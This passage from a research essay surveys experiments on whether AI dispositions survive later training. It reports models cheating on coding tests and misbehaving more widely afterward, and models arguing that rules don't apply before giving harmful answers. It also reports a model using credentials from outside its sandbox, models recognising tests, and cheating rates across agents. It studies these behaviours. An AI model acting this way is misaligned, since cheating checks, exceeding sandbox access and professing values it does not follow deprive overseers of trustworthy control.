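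A few contrary examples can do more damage than many neutral ones. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,192 choices in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. A model that had read about the charter then followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 examples (2%) with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. In CoinRun, a similar share of unusual examples had corrected the agent's goal. Both results make sense if the other 98% of the training fits either goal equally well, because the few examples that distinguish the goals then determine which one the model learns.

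The model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar mismatch between what a model said and what it did. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often start to misbehave in other ways, and the researchers hoped to prevent this by having a model read documents saying that such cheating is acceptable and useful to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that hadn't read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor way to tell whether a disposition has survived.

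Overall scores can also hide changes in a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes changes that a single average would have missed because they were concentrated in a few kinds of behavior.

When training directly rewards breaking a rule, the rule may survive in a distorted form. After 60 steps of the training that rewarded harmful answers to disguised requests, Khursheed and colleagues' original model gave such answers 82% of the time, and the models with rules 60%. After 120 steps, the rates differed little. But in 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rules first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade is only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. People argue in much the same way when they want to keep a principle and still enjoy something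 it forbids.

Jagadeesh and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained models to give bad medical advice. A model without their training on beneficial traits became much worse outside medicine, losing 0.36 points on a general measure of misalignment, while the model with that training lost only 0.08. But the first model had also had no reinforcement learning, so the protection might have come from reinforcement learning in general.

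A model's behavior can also change within a conversation, without any change to its weights. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models from ten organizations drifted away from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that models with stronger reasoning did not reliably drift less. One exchange reminding the model of its usual manner restored that manner. The study measured style and relied mainly on one session, so its findings may not apply to honesty or refusals.

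Together, these experiments weaken the prediction that continued learning helps a disposition survive. Dispositions lasted best when later training rewarded them, rehearsed them or at least didn't conflict with them. That fits the rival prediction about corrective feedback. But rehearsing old examples is different from checking whether users ended up knowing the truth, and none of these experiments compared such checks with the four features.

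### Predicting side effects

If developers could predict which traits a new round of training will change, they could check those first. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, flattery and power-seeking, measured how the other traits changed, and compared ways of predicting those changes (*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*).

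| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

Human psychology helps only a little in predicting how training a model on one trait will affect its others. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, but training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and caring, and more willing to help with harmful requests.

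The figure of 0.58 is more surprising because that method ignores which trait the training was meant to change. Much of the side effect was a general drift. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift closely matched the difference between that model and its base model, the version from before it was trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost anything partly undid the earlier training, much as the chemistry lessons did.

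Liu and colleagues worked with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained models on 49 of them, one at a time, and measured the effect on the rest. Suppose a model acts on some value in a share a of the situations that test it, and in a share b after training on a different value. The effect is

(b − a)/(1 − a) if b is at least a, and (b − a)/a otherwise.

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it closes half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

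Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects (correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the values predicted them much better (0.45). A similarity score is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty, so no similarity measure could have achieved a correlation above about 0.89.

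In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on 64 sets of six values. The more alike the values in a set were internally, the better the model kept to them after the researchers added to the conversation a response that violated them (a correlation of 0.43). How well a disposition fits with a model's other dispositions might therefore matter as much as any feature of the disposition itself.

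Neither study tests the predictions drawn from human drives. Both measured the side effects of training a disposition, not whether the disposition survived, and the comparison with people used correlations between personality traits rather than evidence of which drives generalized. The studies do give a reason to distrust predictions based on how a disposition is described. Trying the training on another model first seems to predict the results better.

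### Successive releases

Changes between successive released models can look like direct evidence about survival. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in 39% of scenarios when Anthropic tested it with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported 3.1% for its more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that a good disposition survived a capability gain. Anthropic trained the newer model anew and changed its safety training along with its abilities. The fall of about 36 percentage points combines both effects, and the total doesn't reveal how much each contributed. Greater capability might have raised the rate by 10 points while better safety training cut it by 46, or capability might have cut it by 10 and safety training by 26. Test recognition could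 also account for part of the fall, since Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

Comparisons between companies are no easier to interpret. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
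| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The three models that cheated least are also among the most capable on the market, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to bring more cheating. But the companies that make them may spend the most on safety training. Even the two Google models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap between them to any one cause.

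OpenAI's models show a similar trend over a longer period. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness. But companies test models before release and can retrain those that do badly, so the released models leave out some of the failures. Studies of evolutionary traps have the opposite bias, toward failures.

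These figures provide little evidence for or against any of the predictions. Companies could learn more by testing the intermediate versions of a single model, which they already save.
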